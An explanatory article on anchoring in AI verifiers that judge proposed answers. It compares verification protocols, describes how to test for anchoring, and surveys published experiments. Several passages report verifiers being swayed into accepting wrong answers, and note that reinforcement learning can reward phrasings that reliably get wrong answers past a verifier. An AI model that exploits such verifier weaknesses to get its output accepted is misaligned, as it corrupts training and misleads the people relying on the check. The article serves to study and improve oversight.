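# Anchoring of AI verifiers on the answers they check

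## What a verifier sees, and why a wrong answer may pass

An AI verifier is a model, usually a large language model, that decides whether a proposed answer to a question is correct. Developers rely on verifiers because people cannot read everything that AI systems produce, and because most questions outside exams have no answer key. The verifier usually reads the proposed answer before working out its own, which can make it more likely to judge that answer correct. Psychologists call this effect anchoring.

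*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses this school arithmetic problem: Leo starts with 20 apples, gives half to his sister, buys a bag of 12, and bakes 5 in a pie. He has 10 apples after giving half away, 22 after buying the bag, and 17 after baking the pie. An AI assistant answers 11. It could have reached 11 by adding the bag before halving: 20 plus 12 is 32, half of 32 is 16, and 16 minus 5 is 11. Each of these calculations is correct, but the steps are in the wrong order.

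A program usually puts the question and the assistant's answer into one prompt and asks for a verdict in a single call. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) gave each verifier the problem and the answer, and had it reason in writing before finishing with "correct" or "incorrect". A language model writes one piece at a time, and each piece depends on all the text before it (its context). The number 11, with any working attached, is therefore in the context before the verifier writes its first line. The verifier may work through the story in order, get 17 and reject the answer. It may also follow the assistant's steps, confirm that half of 32 is 16 and that 16 less 5 is 11, and accept. Telling the verifier to solve the problem first does not remove the 11, which is still in the context while it writes its solution.

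### The terms, and what a pass is worth

The proposed answer, with or without its working, is the candidate answer. A reference answer is one that the verifier receives as a standard of comparison; a person, a stronger model or the verifier itself may have written it. Passing Leo's 11 is a false acceptance, and failing a candidate of 17 is a false rejection. Each error has a rate with its own denominator:

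- false acceptance rate = wrong candidates accepted ÷ all wrong candidates
- false rejection rate = correct candidates rejected ÷ all correct candidates

Papers use different terms for the verifier and its errors. Many call the verifier a judge. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, uses the terms "false positives" and "false negatives". Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, report a "correct rejection rate", which is one minus the false acceptance rate, and an "incorrect rejection rate", which is the false rejection rate.

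Anyone deciding whether to trust a check mostly wants a further number, the chance that an answer is right given that it passed. *Odds Law* (2026), a theoretical paper on combining unreliable components, derives it from Bayes' rule. Acceptance multiplies the odds that a candidate is correct by a fixed factor:

odds after acceptance = odds before × (1 − false rejection rate) ÷ false acceptance rate

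Suppose a solver is right 70% of the time, and a verifier accepts 90% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Because the verifier accepts correct answers three times as often as wrong ones, acceptance raises the odds that an answer is right from 7:3 to 7:1, or 87.5%. If the verifier accepts 60% of wrong answers instead, about 78% of accepted answers are right. If it accepts 90% of them, acceptance gives no information about whether an answer is right. Lu and colleagues call the share of accepted answers that are correct the verifier's precision, and the difference between precision and the solver's accuracy the "verifier gain". The gain is 17.5 points in the first case, about 8 in the second and zero in the third. The calculation assumes that the verifier is no more likely to accept this solver's wrong answers than other wrong answers. That assumption is often doubtful, for a reason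 discussed below.

### Where such verifiers work

Anchoring is least of a problem in benchmark scoring, because an answer key exists. *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents, gives its judge model the question, the reference answer and the predicted answer, and allows only a yes or no reply. The judge mostly has to compare answers, not solve the problem. Comparing still takes some judgement. *AutoVerifier* (2026) points out that 1 + 3.14 is not the same as 1 + π in an exact computation, but can be acceptable in an applied problem that expects a rounded value.

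Verifiers filter answers without an answer key. In rejection sampling, which Lu and colleagues analyse, a solver keeps producing answers until the verifier accepts one. A false rejection leads to another attempt, while a false acceptance ends the search with a wrong answer. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), which describes a system for olympiad mathematics, makes the same observation about proof search. During search, the system's verifier accepts a proof only if it receives full marks in all 16 separate judgments.

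*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews verifiers in reinforcement learning, where the verifier's verdict on a model's answer becomes the reward. When the verifier accepts a wrong answer, training reinforces that answer. If a particular phrasing reliably gets wrong answers accepted, training can reinforce that phrasing too.

Verifiers also check other agents. *Let's Think in Two Steps* studies models that judge an agent's actions, and their verdicts are used to select which behaviour later systems learn to copy. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) also describes judges that decide whether a draft needs another revision or arbitrate between agents in a longer workflow. Most of these cases have no reference answer, so the verifier has only the question, the candidate and whatever it can work out.

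### Anchoring, and why a candidate is more than an anchor

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman ran the classic demonstration of anchoring. They spun a wheel of fortune, asked participants whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. As Kapetanovic and colleagues retell it, the median estimate was 25% when the wheel showed 10 and 45% when it showed 65. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this to people starting from the number in front of them and adjusting too little. Paying participants for accuracy did not shrink the effect.

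In a companion experiment without the wheel, high school students had five seconds to estimate a product. Those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median estimate of 2,250, and those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Here the anchor was the student's own unfinished calculation. A verifier's own answer can therefore also be an anchor if a protocol asks it to produce one and then judge with that answer in view. Calling a verifier anchored describes how its verdicts shift, and does not imply that a language model adjusts from a starting point as people may.

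The wheel's number has no connection with the United Nations, but a candidate answer is evidence, sometimes strong evidence, because it comes from a system that tried to solve the problem. Suppose a solver gets 90% of some class of questions right, a verifier working alone gets 60%, and their errors are unrelated. The candidate is right and the verifier wrong on 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% of questions. The reverse holds on 0.6 × 0.1 = 6%. When the two disagree, the candidate is therefore six times as likely as the verifier's answer to be right, and deferring to it is sensible. If the two accuracies were swapped, the verifier's answer would be six times as likely to be right, and deferring to the candidate would be a bad mistake.

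Anchoring is a shift of the verdict towards something the verifier was shown, beyond what that thing is worth as evidence, so not every influence of the candidate on the verdict is anchoring. Kapetanovic and colleagues showed their judges earlier scores drawn at random, which were worth nothing as evidence, so any shift towards them was anchoring. This separation is harder with real candidates, which may be worth something as evidence. Their errors also tend to look like plausible answers. *The Civilization Framework* (2026), a study of communication between AI agents, imitates this with misleading claims that are near misses. Each superficially fits every constraint in the question, for example by giving a publication date instead of the date of the event.

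### Four reasons a wrong answer passes

Suppose a verifier has just accepted 11. Anchoring is one explanation among several, and the remedies differ.

The verifier may be unable to solve the problem. This is unlikely with Leo's apples, which are too easy, but *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) lists recent events, rare entities and specialised domains as more realistic cases for a judge without a reference. The verifier then judges the candidate answer by how it reads. Rearranging what the verifier sees doesn't supply the missing knowledge, but an outside reference answer does, because the verifier then only has to compare the two answers. Some answers can also be checked without solving the problem, for example by substituting a proposed root into its equation. The verifier prompt in *ODSA* (2026) relies on this. It gives the model the problem and the final answer without the working,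 tells it to assume the answer is wrong and test it against every condition, and asks for a fresh solution only if every attempt at refutation fails. When the verifier can't solve the problem, requiring the candidate to match the verifier's own answer would also stop most wrong candidates, but it would stop the correct ones too.

A verifier may also be able to solve the problem but be swayed by the candidate answer. For example, it answers 17 when given only the question, but accepts 11 as correct when shown that answer with tidy working. This is anchoring in the strict sense, and it is the cause that a change of protocol addresses most directly, by keeping the candidate out of the context until the verifier has its own answer. The working deserves as much attention as the number. Cai and colleagues, whose judges check answers about images, observe that an explanation may help a judge assess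 the reasoning but also adds text that supports the answer and competes with the evidence. If the protocol brings the candidate back for a final verdict, it may still sway the verifier.

A third possibility is that the verifier makes the same mistake on its own. It too adds the bag before halving, gets 11 without having seen the candidate, and finds that the answers agree. Hiding the candidate does not prevent this, and may mislead the reader further, since agreement between two separate attempts looks like confirmation. *Grading the Graders* (2026) makes the general objection that another language model's answer is external to the system under test but not independent of it, because the errors arise in the same way. The assumption behind the odds formula also fails in this case.

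Two quantities distinguish shared mistakes from plain inability. The solve rate is the share of questions the verifier answers correctly when it sees only the question. The error coincidence rate is the share of wrong candidates for which the verifier's own answer is the same wrong answer. A verifier with a modest solve rate can still have a low error coincidence rate if its mistakes are spread across many different answers. Lowering the coincidence rate usually means changing which model solves the question, so Lu and colleagues treat a model checking itself, another model from the same family, and a model from a different family as separate settings. A reference that does not come from a language model, such as a measured value or the result of running a program, avoids the problem.

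Finally, the verifier may tend to say "correct" whatever it reads. It passes 11 and 17, and would have passed 12. *SLMJury* calls this a "default accept" bias, and *Let's Think in Two Steps* uses "agreement bias" for the over-validation of agents. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* uses a related term, "epistemic bias", for models that accept correct solutions more reliably than they reject incorrect ones. A bias towards accepting lowers the false rejection rate but raises the false acceptance rate. Cai and colleagues use signal detection theory to separate this bias from a weaker ability to tell right from wrong. Showing the candidate later does little to reduce the bias if the verifier still gives the verdict. Having a program compare the verifier's own answer with the candidate helps more, because the model then gives no verdict. A stricter bar, like the 16 unanimous judgments in the olympiad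 system, also counters the bias but causes more false rejections.

We can't tell from one accepted 11 which of these happened, and more than one can contribute. Asking the same verifier the question several times, without the proposed answer, narrows down the cause. Getting mostly 17 points to anchoring or the general lean, getting mostly 11 points to a shared mistake, and getting various other numbers points to a verifier that cannot do the sum.

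### Five protocols

Verification protocols differ in when, if ever, the verifier sees the candidate answer and in what else it sees alongside it. In the self-reference method of Lin and colleagues, the verifier's own separately produced answer goes into the judging prompt as the reference answer. Commit-first verification also starts from the verifier's own answer, but fixes it before the candidate appears and passes the candidate only if the two match. An outside reference can be used only if one already exists. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that its own reference-based score cannot select among answers in live use when there is no known-correct answer.

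Of these methods, candidate-hidden re-solving goes furthest in keeping the candidate answer out of view, because the verifier solves the question again in a fresh context that doesn't include it. *VADE* (2026), a system that builds test tasks for AI agents from professional sources, applies this method to whole analyses. Its worker agent reproduces an analysis from the same evidence without ever seeing the conclusion.

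| Protocol | What the verifier sees, and when | What settles the verdict | Leo's apples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate in view | Question and candidate together, from the start | The verifier's judgement | Reads the question and 11, then says "correct" or "incorrect" |
| Self-reference | Question alone; then, in a new call, question, candidate and its own earlier answer | The verifier's judgement, with its own answer as the reference | Answers 17; later reads 17 and 11 side by side and gives a verdict |
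| Commit-first | Question alone; the candidate only once its own answer is fixed | A match between the two answers | Fixes 17; then sees 11; no match, so 11 fails |
| Outside reference | Question, candidate and a reference answer from a person or a stronger model | The verifier's judgement of whether candidate and reference agree | Reads 11 beside a 17 from the answer key |
| Candidate hidden | Question alone, in a fresh context; the candidate never | A comparison outside the verifier's context | Answers 17; a program compares it with 11 |

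## How to test whether a verifier is anchored

The choice between these protocols depends on how many of a verifier's false acceptances come from anchoring. A developer can measure this with questions whose answers are known. The verifier answers each question without seeing a proposed answer, and separately judges a wrong answer to the same question. The developer then compares the two results.

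### The paired test

Each question needs a wrong candidate answer and, if possible, a right one. The verifier never sees the answer key, which is used only for marking. The wrong candidates should come from the solver that the verifier will check in practice, because a verifier's leniency can depend on which solver made the error. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that all six of their models accepted their own wrong answers more readily than those of other models.

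1. Give the verifier each question alone and record the answer itself, not only whether it is right.
2. In a fresh context, show the question with the wrong candidate and ask for a verdict. Do the same with the right candidate in another fresh context. Allow as much reasoning as in step 1.
3. Sort the verdicts by whether the verifier solved the question in step 1.
4. Repeat step 1 at least once, and count the questions that the verifier solved the first time and now gets wrong.

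The main result is the share of wrong candidate answers that the verifier accepts on questions it can solve alone. Each check needs a fresh context, because a verifier that could still see its own earlier answer would use it as a reference. The test also needs correct candidates, because a verifier that rejects everything would look unanchored if it were tested only on wrong ones.

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), a study of classic psychological effects in language models, shows why step 3 matters. Its anchoring index is 0 when an anchor has no effect and 1 when estimates move the full distance with the anchor. For the model gpt-oss-120B, the median index was 0 on general-knowledge questions and between 0.90 and 1.01 on questions about invented quantities, where the model had no other information to use. Averaging the two results would hide this difference. However, knowing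 the answer does not always protect a verifier. Lin and colleagues split verdicts in the same way and found that judges were weak on wrong candidates even when they had solved the question.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical test, a developer shows a verifier 200 wrong candidate answers, one per question. The verifier can solve 120 of the questions on its own.

| Questions | Wrong candidates | Accepted | False acceptance rate |
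|---|---|---|---|
| Solved alone | 120 | 48 | 40% |
| Not solved alone | 80 | 60 | 75% |
| All | 200 | 108 | 54% |

On a repeat without candidates, the verifier fails 12 of the 120 questions it had solved. Even if it accepts the wrong candidate every time it has such a lapse, noise explains at most 12 of the 48 acceptances. That leaves 36 acceptances, or 30% of the questions it had solved. The 12 is an estimate from one repeat, with a 95% interval of roughly 7 to 20, so a cautious calculation subtracts 20 and leaves 28.

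Some of those 36 acceptances could still come from a general bias towards "correct", whatever the verifier reads. Candidates with no real content help to separate this bias from anchoring, because they contain no answer that could draw the verifier towards it. *Checking the Checkers* reports that single symbols or generic opening phrases produced an average false acceptance rate of 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 14.6% for GPT-4o.

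The 60 acceptances in the second row provide little evidence about anchoring, because the verifier had no correct answer to be drawn away from. In some cases, the verifier may have made the same mistake on its own, which the answers recorded in step 1 will show. If it also accepts about 75% of the correct candidates for these 80 questions, its acceptance carries no information about whether an answer is correct on questions it can't solve.

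### Why overall accuracy hides the effect

Suppose the same developer also shows the verifier 800 right candidates, and it accepts 760 of them. Its overall accuracy is then (760 + 92) ÷ 1,000, or 85.2%, compared with 80% for a verifier that accepts everything. Now suppose a new protocol eliminates the 36 acceptances that noise could not explain. The false acceptance rate falls from 54% to 36%, a large improvement for anyone relying on the check, but overall accuracy rises only to 88.8% because just 200 of the 1,000 candidates are wrong.

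Real verifiers can be more lopsided than this. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested models as judges of feedback on 366 incorrect programs written by high school students. The models recognised more than 96% of valid outputs but fewer than 25% of invalid ones. *Checking the Checkers* cites one verifier that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones on a mathematics benchmark. It also cites one that leaned the other way, AceMath-7B-RM, which accepted only 2.0% of deliberately corrupted answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

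A verifier's false acceptances and false rejections can cancel out in its pass rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) considers a judge with a false acceptance rate of 30% and a false rejection rate of 10%. If 75% of the answers are right, the judge passes 75%, because it wrongly accepts as many as it wrongly rejects. Its pass rate is too high when fewer answers are right and too low when more are. A pass rate that matches the true accuracy is therefore no evidence that individual verdicts are sound, so a tester has to estimate the two error rates separately.

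### How much of the change is noise

Verifiers' judgments vary between runs even without an anchor. *Rating Roulette* (2025) had judges evaluate the same items three times, and on the dialogue benchmark MT-Bench the most reliable model, Qwen 3, gave the same judgment all three times in only 61.3% of cases. A test without step 4 would count much of this variation as the anchor's influence.

*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) shows how much a missing control can distort a comparison. Under pressure to change position, models changed their verdict 5.7 percentage points more often if they had committed to a verdict with a value attached than if they had committed to a bare verdict. But without pressure, they changed bare verdicts 13.3% of the time and verdicts with a value 2.4% of the time. Subtracting these baselines widens the gap to 16 to 17 points.

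Subtraction, as in the worked example, is the simplest correction. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) uses a slightly finer one. If a bias changes a yes-or-no verdict with probability b, and chance independently changes it with probability r, the two sometimes cancel, and the excess over noise is:

observed change − r = b × (1 − 2r)

In the invented example, the observed change is 40% and r is 10%, so b is 37.5%, or 45 questions. Plain subtraction gives 36, which is the more conservative estimate. The paper counts a bias only if the whole 95% interval of the excess lies above five percentage points. Among its 2026 language models, the median judge kept its verdict in 96% of plain repeats but only 78% of cases in the authority-bias test.

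Neither repeating a test nor lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, removes anchoring. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) gives the extreme example of a judge that always picks whichever answer comes first, which makes it perfectly consistent across repeated tests and as biased as a judge can be. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, the temperature setting accounted for between 38% and 100% of each judge's run-to-run variance, but lowering it to zero changed the judges' average severity by at most 9 points in 1,000.

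### Telling anchoring from sensible deference

The paired test alone cannot separate anchoring from reasonable deference to a strong solver, because the verifier does not know that the candidate is wrong. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) addresses this by asking a model 50 factual questions with no anchor, with a high or low number that the prompt says came from a random-number generator, and with the same number attributed to a reliable reference source. Movement towards the "random" number can only be anchoring. Any further movement towards the "reliable" number shows how much weight the model gives to the source. A tester can do the same with candidate answers by telling the verifier that a program picked the answer at random.

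The tester should settle the details of the test before the first run, because anyone who chooses them after seeing the results could pick a version that gives the result they want. To show how design choices can lead to different conclusions, *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) crossed nine models with three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of delivering the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, which produced 2,430 versions of a single anchoring test.

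### Random prior scores

The random prior scores mentioned earlier come from an experiment on AI judges by Kapetanovic and colleagues. They wrote 20 tasks, five each in summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. Each task had one fixed text, which GPT-5.2 had written to be "competent but not exceptional". Eight models scored the texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark, under three conditions. In the first, the judge saw only the task, the text and the marking criteria. In the second, the prompt also described the text as a revision. In the third, it also included an attempt number and a prior score drawn at random from between 0 and 3.99, though the judge had no reason to think it was random. They ran each combination of model, task, condition and temperature 100 times, using four temperatures, and got 185,271 usable scores from 192,000 attempted evaluations.

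The table compares the third condition with the first.

| Judge | Shift in mean score | Change in share passing (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | −0.706 | −22.29 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −14.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −4.40 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −3.06 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −8.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −5.74 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | +0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | +4.19 |

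Seven of the eight shifts in score have 95% intervals below zero, though only just for Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.3-70B. The exception is Llama-3.1-8B. The last two changes in passing are indistinguishable from no change. A small shift can remove many passes if many scores lie near the pass mark, which is how Gemma-2-9B lost more passes than DeepSeek-R1 with about a quarter of the shift. The average shift was −0.05 in code review and between −0.28 and −0.34 in the other three categories. Larger or more capable models were not obviously less affected.

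To study the mechanism, Kapetanovic and colleagues took one creative-writing task on which GPT-4.1 had shown a strong effect and measured the probability it gave each possible first digit of its score. Without a prior score, "5" had a probability of 92.6% and "4" had 7.4%. With one, "4" rose to almost 100%, and it made practically no difference whether the prior score was 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 or 3.9. The model seems to have reacted to being told that the text had failed before, more than to the prior score's value. But Llama-3.2-3B showed this pattern only in part, two larger Llama models did not show it, and on a summarisation task GPT-4.1's scores did rise with the prior score.

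This experiment has two important limits for anyone checking answers. The judge sees a prior score rather than an answer, so there is no working that might persuade it. All the prior scores were also below the pass mark, so the experiment could show only a downward pull, while the main worry with a verifier is that a wrong answer pulls it towards acceptance. The third condition also changes the score, the attempt number and the layout together, and the experiment can't separate their effects without a version containing an irrelevant number. The judges all date from 2025 or earlier.

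### Wrong labels on industry data

A second experiment in the same paper is closer to answer checking because the anchor is a wrong answer. It uses 441 messages from a system that screens messaging campaigns for compliance. People had sorted the messages into three classes, and an earlier classifier had got about half of them right. GPT-4.1 then judged the messages again, with and without a label in the prompt.

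Of the 222 messages that the classifier got wrong, GPT-4.1 classified 48 (21.62%) correctly when it saw no label and 25 (11.26%) when it saw the classifier's wrong label. The paper's headline figure, that anchoring "blocks 48% of error corrections", is this relative fall; the absolute fall is about 10 percentage points. Telling GPT-4.1 only that the message was a revision did not lower the rate (22.97%), so the label block was responsible.

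The classifier had labelled the other 219 messages correctly, and Kapetanovic and colleagues randomly assigned each one of the two wrong labels. GPT-4.1 judged 167 of these messages correctly without a label, but switched to the wrong label on 17 of them (10.18%) when it was shown. This is nearly the paired test, but it lacks a repeat of the unlabelled run to measure noise. However, noise alone should move about as many verdicts away from the assigned label as towards it, and agreement with the label rose from 25 messages to 41, so most of the effect is probably real. The effect is much smaller than the 40% in the invented example, but here the label came with no explanation.

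### Reasoning and warnings as remedies

Two simple remedies are to make the judge reason step by step or to tell it to ignore the anchor. Lou and Sun (2024) found both insufficient in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*. They asked three GPT models for estimates such as next week's share price, adding a low or a high hint. In 151 of 162 comparisons, the answers moved in the direction of the hints. Part of that movement was reasonable, because some hints, such as last week's highest price, were useful evidence.

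Kapetanovic and colleagues tested both remedies against their uninformative prior scores, using GPT-4.1 on one summarisation task. The prior score lowered the mean score by 0.43 with the ordinary prompt, by 0.63 with step-by-step reasoning and by 0.46 with a warning to disregard it. With the warning, scores no longer rose and fell with the prior score, but they stayed just as far below the level without one. A test that varied the prior score but never removed it would have missed this remaining effect.

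The warning worked better on the industry data. Accuracy on the 219 messages was 74.43% both with and without the wrong label, and the share of correct judgments that switched to the label fell to 4.29%. Step-by-step reasoning made GPT-4.1 better at the task without making it less anchored. On the messages that the classifier had got wrong, reasoning doubled the share GPT-4.1 corrected when it saw the label, from 11.26% to 22.52%. But it raised the share corrected without the label even more, to 36.94%, so the label now lowered the correction rate by 14 points instead of 10. A remedy therefore needs its own baseline, measured with the remedy in place but without the label.

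Longer reasoning does not seem to help either. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) gave seven models from four families 30 short management scenarios covering six biases, each in a neutral version and a version with the bias built in. The models that could reason at length had limits of up to 8,192 tokens (word fragments). An anchor moved the choices of all seven models, by an average of 0.163 of the answer scale's length, or about one and a half steps on an 11-point scale. Anchoring did not reliably decline as the models reasoned more.

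This result covers a narrower range of reasoning lengths than the token ceilings suggest. In Kraishan's logs, GPT-5.1 used about 117 reasoning tokens at every ceiling above zero, while Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 620 at the highest. Only five scenarios tested anchoring, and all were judgment calls, so the model could not work out an answer and compare it with the anchor, as it could with an arithmetic problem. For a verifier, more reasoning may well raise the solve rate, and the paired test would show whether it also lowers false acceptance on solvable questions. Asking the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering lowered anchoring on all five scenarios, but only by 0.015, just short of statistical significance.

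### True, flipped and placebo labels

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, use source labels to anchor judges. Five small open models compared two summaries of the same document and chose the better one or a tie. In the main experiments, the same language model had written both summaries, so neither deserved to win because of its source. The judges saw the pairs without labels, with labels attributing one summary to a language model and the other to an older extraction method, with those labels swapped, or with a credible-looking placebo badge that carried no information. In a fifth condition, the judges chose under swapped labels and then saw the true ones.

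Each judge worked under three protocols. In the baseline, the judge gave a direct verdict with a short explanation. In structured reasoning, it first considered accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. In the third protocol, "proof before preference", it had to write notes with quoted evidence on each criterion. Once the notes were locked, it gave scores and a verdict based on them.

The paper's measure, label-anchoring in outcomes, compares verdicts with and without labels. It divides the increase in verdicts for the summary that the label favours by the sum of all increases, whether for that summary, the other one or a tie. For example, Llama-3.1-8B chose the first summary, which the label favoured, in 470 of 1,000 pairs without labels and in 860 with them. No other verdict became more common, so the measure is 1.

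A ratio of this kind shows the direction of movement but not its size. With the original labels, the baseline scored 1 for every model, on shifts of 29 to 51 points. Proof before preference scored 0.77 for Qwen2.5-7B on a shift of only one point. A score near zero can also accompany a large shift. With swapped labels, the baseline scored about 0 even though the verdicts shifted by 21 to 25 points, because they didn't move towards the summary counted as favoured. The direction of this shift is uncertain, since the paper's definition and its results table are inconsistent about which summary that was. Anyone using the measure should report the shift in points beside it.

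Structured reasoning had the largest shifts of any protocol. The original labels moved its verdicts by 55 to 71 points, more than they moved the baseline's for every model. This is consistent with the summarisation test with GPT-4.1, where step-by-step reasoning did harm. In three of the five models, the placebo badge moved the baseline's verdicts by 42 to 49 points towards the favoured summary. Padding one summary with redundant text moved verdicts by 4 to 11 points under the baseline, 9 to 14 under structured reasoning and at most 2 under proof before preference. This result is relevant to checking candidate answers with long-winded working.

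Proof before preference looks excellent on these numbers, but its results are stable partly because it called 82% to 94% of the unlabelled pairs a tie, while the baseline never did. Those ties were mostly correct, since two people who checked 100 of the pairs marked 94 and 92 of them as ties. But a verifier that must accept or reject an answer can't call a tie, and pairs of equal quality can't show whether the protocol still detects a real difference. Tapwal and colleagues also give no confidence intervals.

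The fifth condition doesn't measure how many verdicts would change if judges were simply asked again, an omission that is easy to repeat in any test that reveals information partway through. After learning the true labels, judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts under the baseline and structured reasoning, against 5% to 22% under proof before preference. Some of those verdicts might have changed whatever the labels said. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of models that monitor other models' reasoning, controls for this by also asking the monitor to reconsider without showing it anything new, then subtracting the resulting changes.

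## Letting the verifier use its own answer as the reference

GPT-4.1 already had the anchor in its context when it reasoned step by step in the tests above. Self-reference avoids this by having the verifier first solve the question in a separate call. The program then pastes the whole reply, including the working, under the heading "reference answer" in the judging prompt, next to the candidate answer.

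Telling the verifier to solve the problem first within a single call takes less compute, but leaves the candidate answer in its context while it writes its solution. With self-reference, the wrong answer of 11 for Leo's apples can't affect the verifier's own answer of 17. It can still affect the verdict, because the verifier has both answers and must decide which is right. Commit-first verification removes that decision.

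### The first version, in 2023

Using the verifier's own answer as the reference goes back to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). The researchers had GPT-4 compare answers from two chatbots and noticed that it misjudged mathematics questions it could solve. One question asked for the total cost of five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, which is $280. One chatbot answered $115 and the other $295. As judge, GPT-4 correctly calculated the subtotals as $100, $90 and $90, but added them up to $295 and declared the second chatbot right. When asked the question separately, it answered $280.

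The first remedy was a prompt telling GPT-4 to solve the question independently before comparing the answers. This helped, but GPT-4 still sometimes repeated a chatbot's mistake. One question asked how many integers satisfy |x + 5| < 10. The first chatbot gave the correct answer, 19. The second found that the integers run from −14 to 4 but counted them as 20. GPT-4 copied the second chatbot's working into its own solution, including the miscount, and marked 19 as wrong. When it solved the question without seeing the chatbots' answers, it got 19.

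Zheng and colleagues called the second remedy reference-guided judging. GPT-4 first answered the question independently, and they then put its answer in the judging prompt as the reference. They compared the three prompts on ten mathematics questions. The answers came from two small models, LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B, and GPT-4 saw each pair in both orders. A failure means GPT-4 called an incorrect answer correct.

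| Prompt | Failures in 20 judgments |
|---|---|
| Default | 14 |
| Solve first, with the answers in view | 6 |
| GPT-4's own answer as the reference | 3 |

The fall from 14 to 3 is too large to be chance, but the fall from 6 to 3 could be, especially as the 20 judgments cover only ten questions. So the experiment is weak evidence that a separate call works better than an instruction to solve first. The default prompt also tells the judge to consider helpfulness, depth, creativity and several other qualities, while the other two name only correctness and helpfulness, which may explain some of the improvement. The counts are mainly of historical interest, since they describe GPT-4 in 2023 on questions that current models find easy. The copied miscount is more informative, because it shows how an instruction to solve independently can fail.

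### A larger test in 2025

Lin and colleagues tested self-reference on a much larger scale in September 2025. Their eleven verifiers came from the Llama, Mistral, Gemini and Gemma families, and none was newer than May 2025. Of the 21 tasks, 14 were subject areas of MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, and three were sets of school mathematics problems. In the other four, the candidate answer was another model's choice of which of two chatbot replies people had preferred. Three mostly weaker models (Ministral 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B) supplied the candidate answers. Each task had 100 questions, so each verifier judged 300 candidate answers per task, or 4,200 across the MMLU-Pro subjects.

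For MMLU-Pro and the mathematics tasks, the ordinary prompt already included an instruction to begin by "independently solving the user question step-by-step". The self-reference prompt kept this instruction and added the verifier's earlier answer, with its working. On these tasks, the verifier was therefore instructed to solve the question first under both prompts, with the candidate answer in view, and the experiment tests the effect of also giving it an answer it had written beforehand.

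#### How the verifiers did without a reference

Under the ordinary prompt, every verifier marked too many candidates correct. On average across MMLU-Pro, the mathematics set GSM8K and the writing questions of MT-Bench, the share marked correct exceeded the share that were actually correct by 11 to 22 percentage points. The excess was only 1 to 7 points on GSM8K, where nearly all the candidates were right, and 23 to 36 points on the writing questions. False rejections offset false acceptances in these figures, so an excess of 22 points means the verifier wrongly accepted at least 22% of all candidates.

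Verifiers seemed to judge much better on questions they could solve themselves. On MMLU-Pro, their F1 scores were 86% to 91% on those questions and 33% to 55% on the rest. F1 is an average of the share of accepted answers that are right and the share of right answers that the verifier accepts. It also depends on the share of candidates that are right. If that share is p, a verifier that accepts everything scores 2p ÷ (1 + p), which is 89% when 80% of the candidates are right and 46% when 30% are. Questions that a verifier can solve tend to be easier, so more of the candidates are right, and much of the gap could come from this alone.

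Lin and colleagues therefore also split the questions by whether the candidate was right. The group that matters for anchoring is the questions the verifier solved and the candidate got wrong. On MMLU-Pro, even strong verifiers such as Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Medium 3 scored only about 60% F1 in this group, and scores across all eleven verifiers ranged from 46% to 75%. On the writing questions the best score was 44%.

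These scores aren't directly comparable with a false acceptance rate. Under the paper's definition, F1 would be zero in a group with no right answers, so the scores presumably count rejected wrong answers as true positives. In that case, a verifier with a score of F rejected F ÷ (2 − F) of the wrong candidates. At 60%, it rejected about 43% and accepted 57%. If the figures are plain accuracy instead, as the wording of one caption suggests, it accepted 40%. Either way, verifiers that could produce the right answer accepted a large share of wrong ones.

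#### Is a good solver a good judge?

Earlier studies disagreed on whether models that solve questions well also judge answers well. Lin and colleagues found that, across whole datasets, better solvers were usually better judges. But this doesn't show that a verifier uses its ability to solve a particular question when it judges an answer to it. On an easy question, the verifier is likely to solve it and the candidate answer is likely to be right, so a verifier that tends to label answers correct is likely to judge it accurately. Solving and judging accuracy can therefore be correlated even if the verifier never uses its ability to solve the question when judging.

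Partial correlation removes this effect. It compares right candidates only with other right candidates, and wrong ones only with other wrong ones. Within those groups, it measures whether the verifier judges better on the questions it can solve. A value of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. If S stands for solving the question, J for judging the candidate correctly and C for the candidate being correct, the formula is:

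partial correlation of S and J = (r<sub>SJ</sub> − r<sub>SC</sub> × r<sub>JC</sub>) ÷ √[(1 − r<sub>SC</sub>²)(1 − r<sub>JC</sub>²)]

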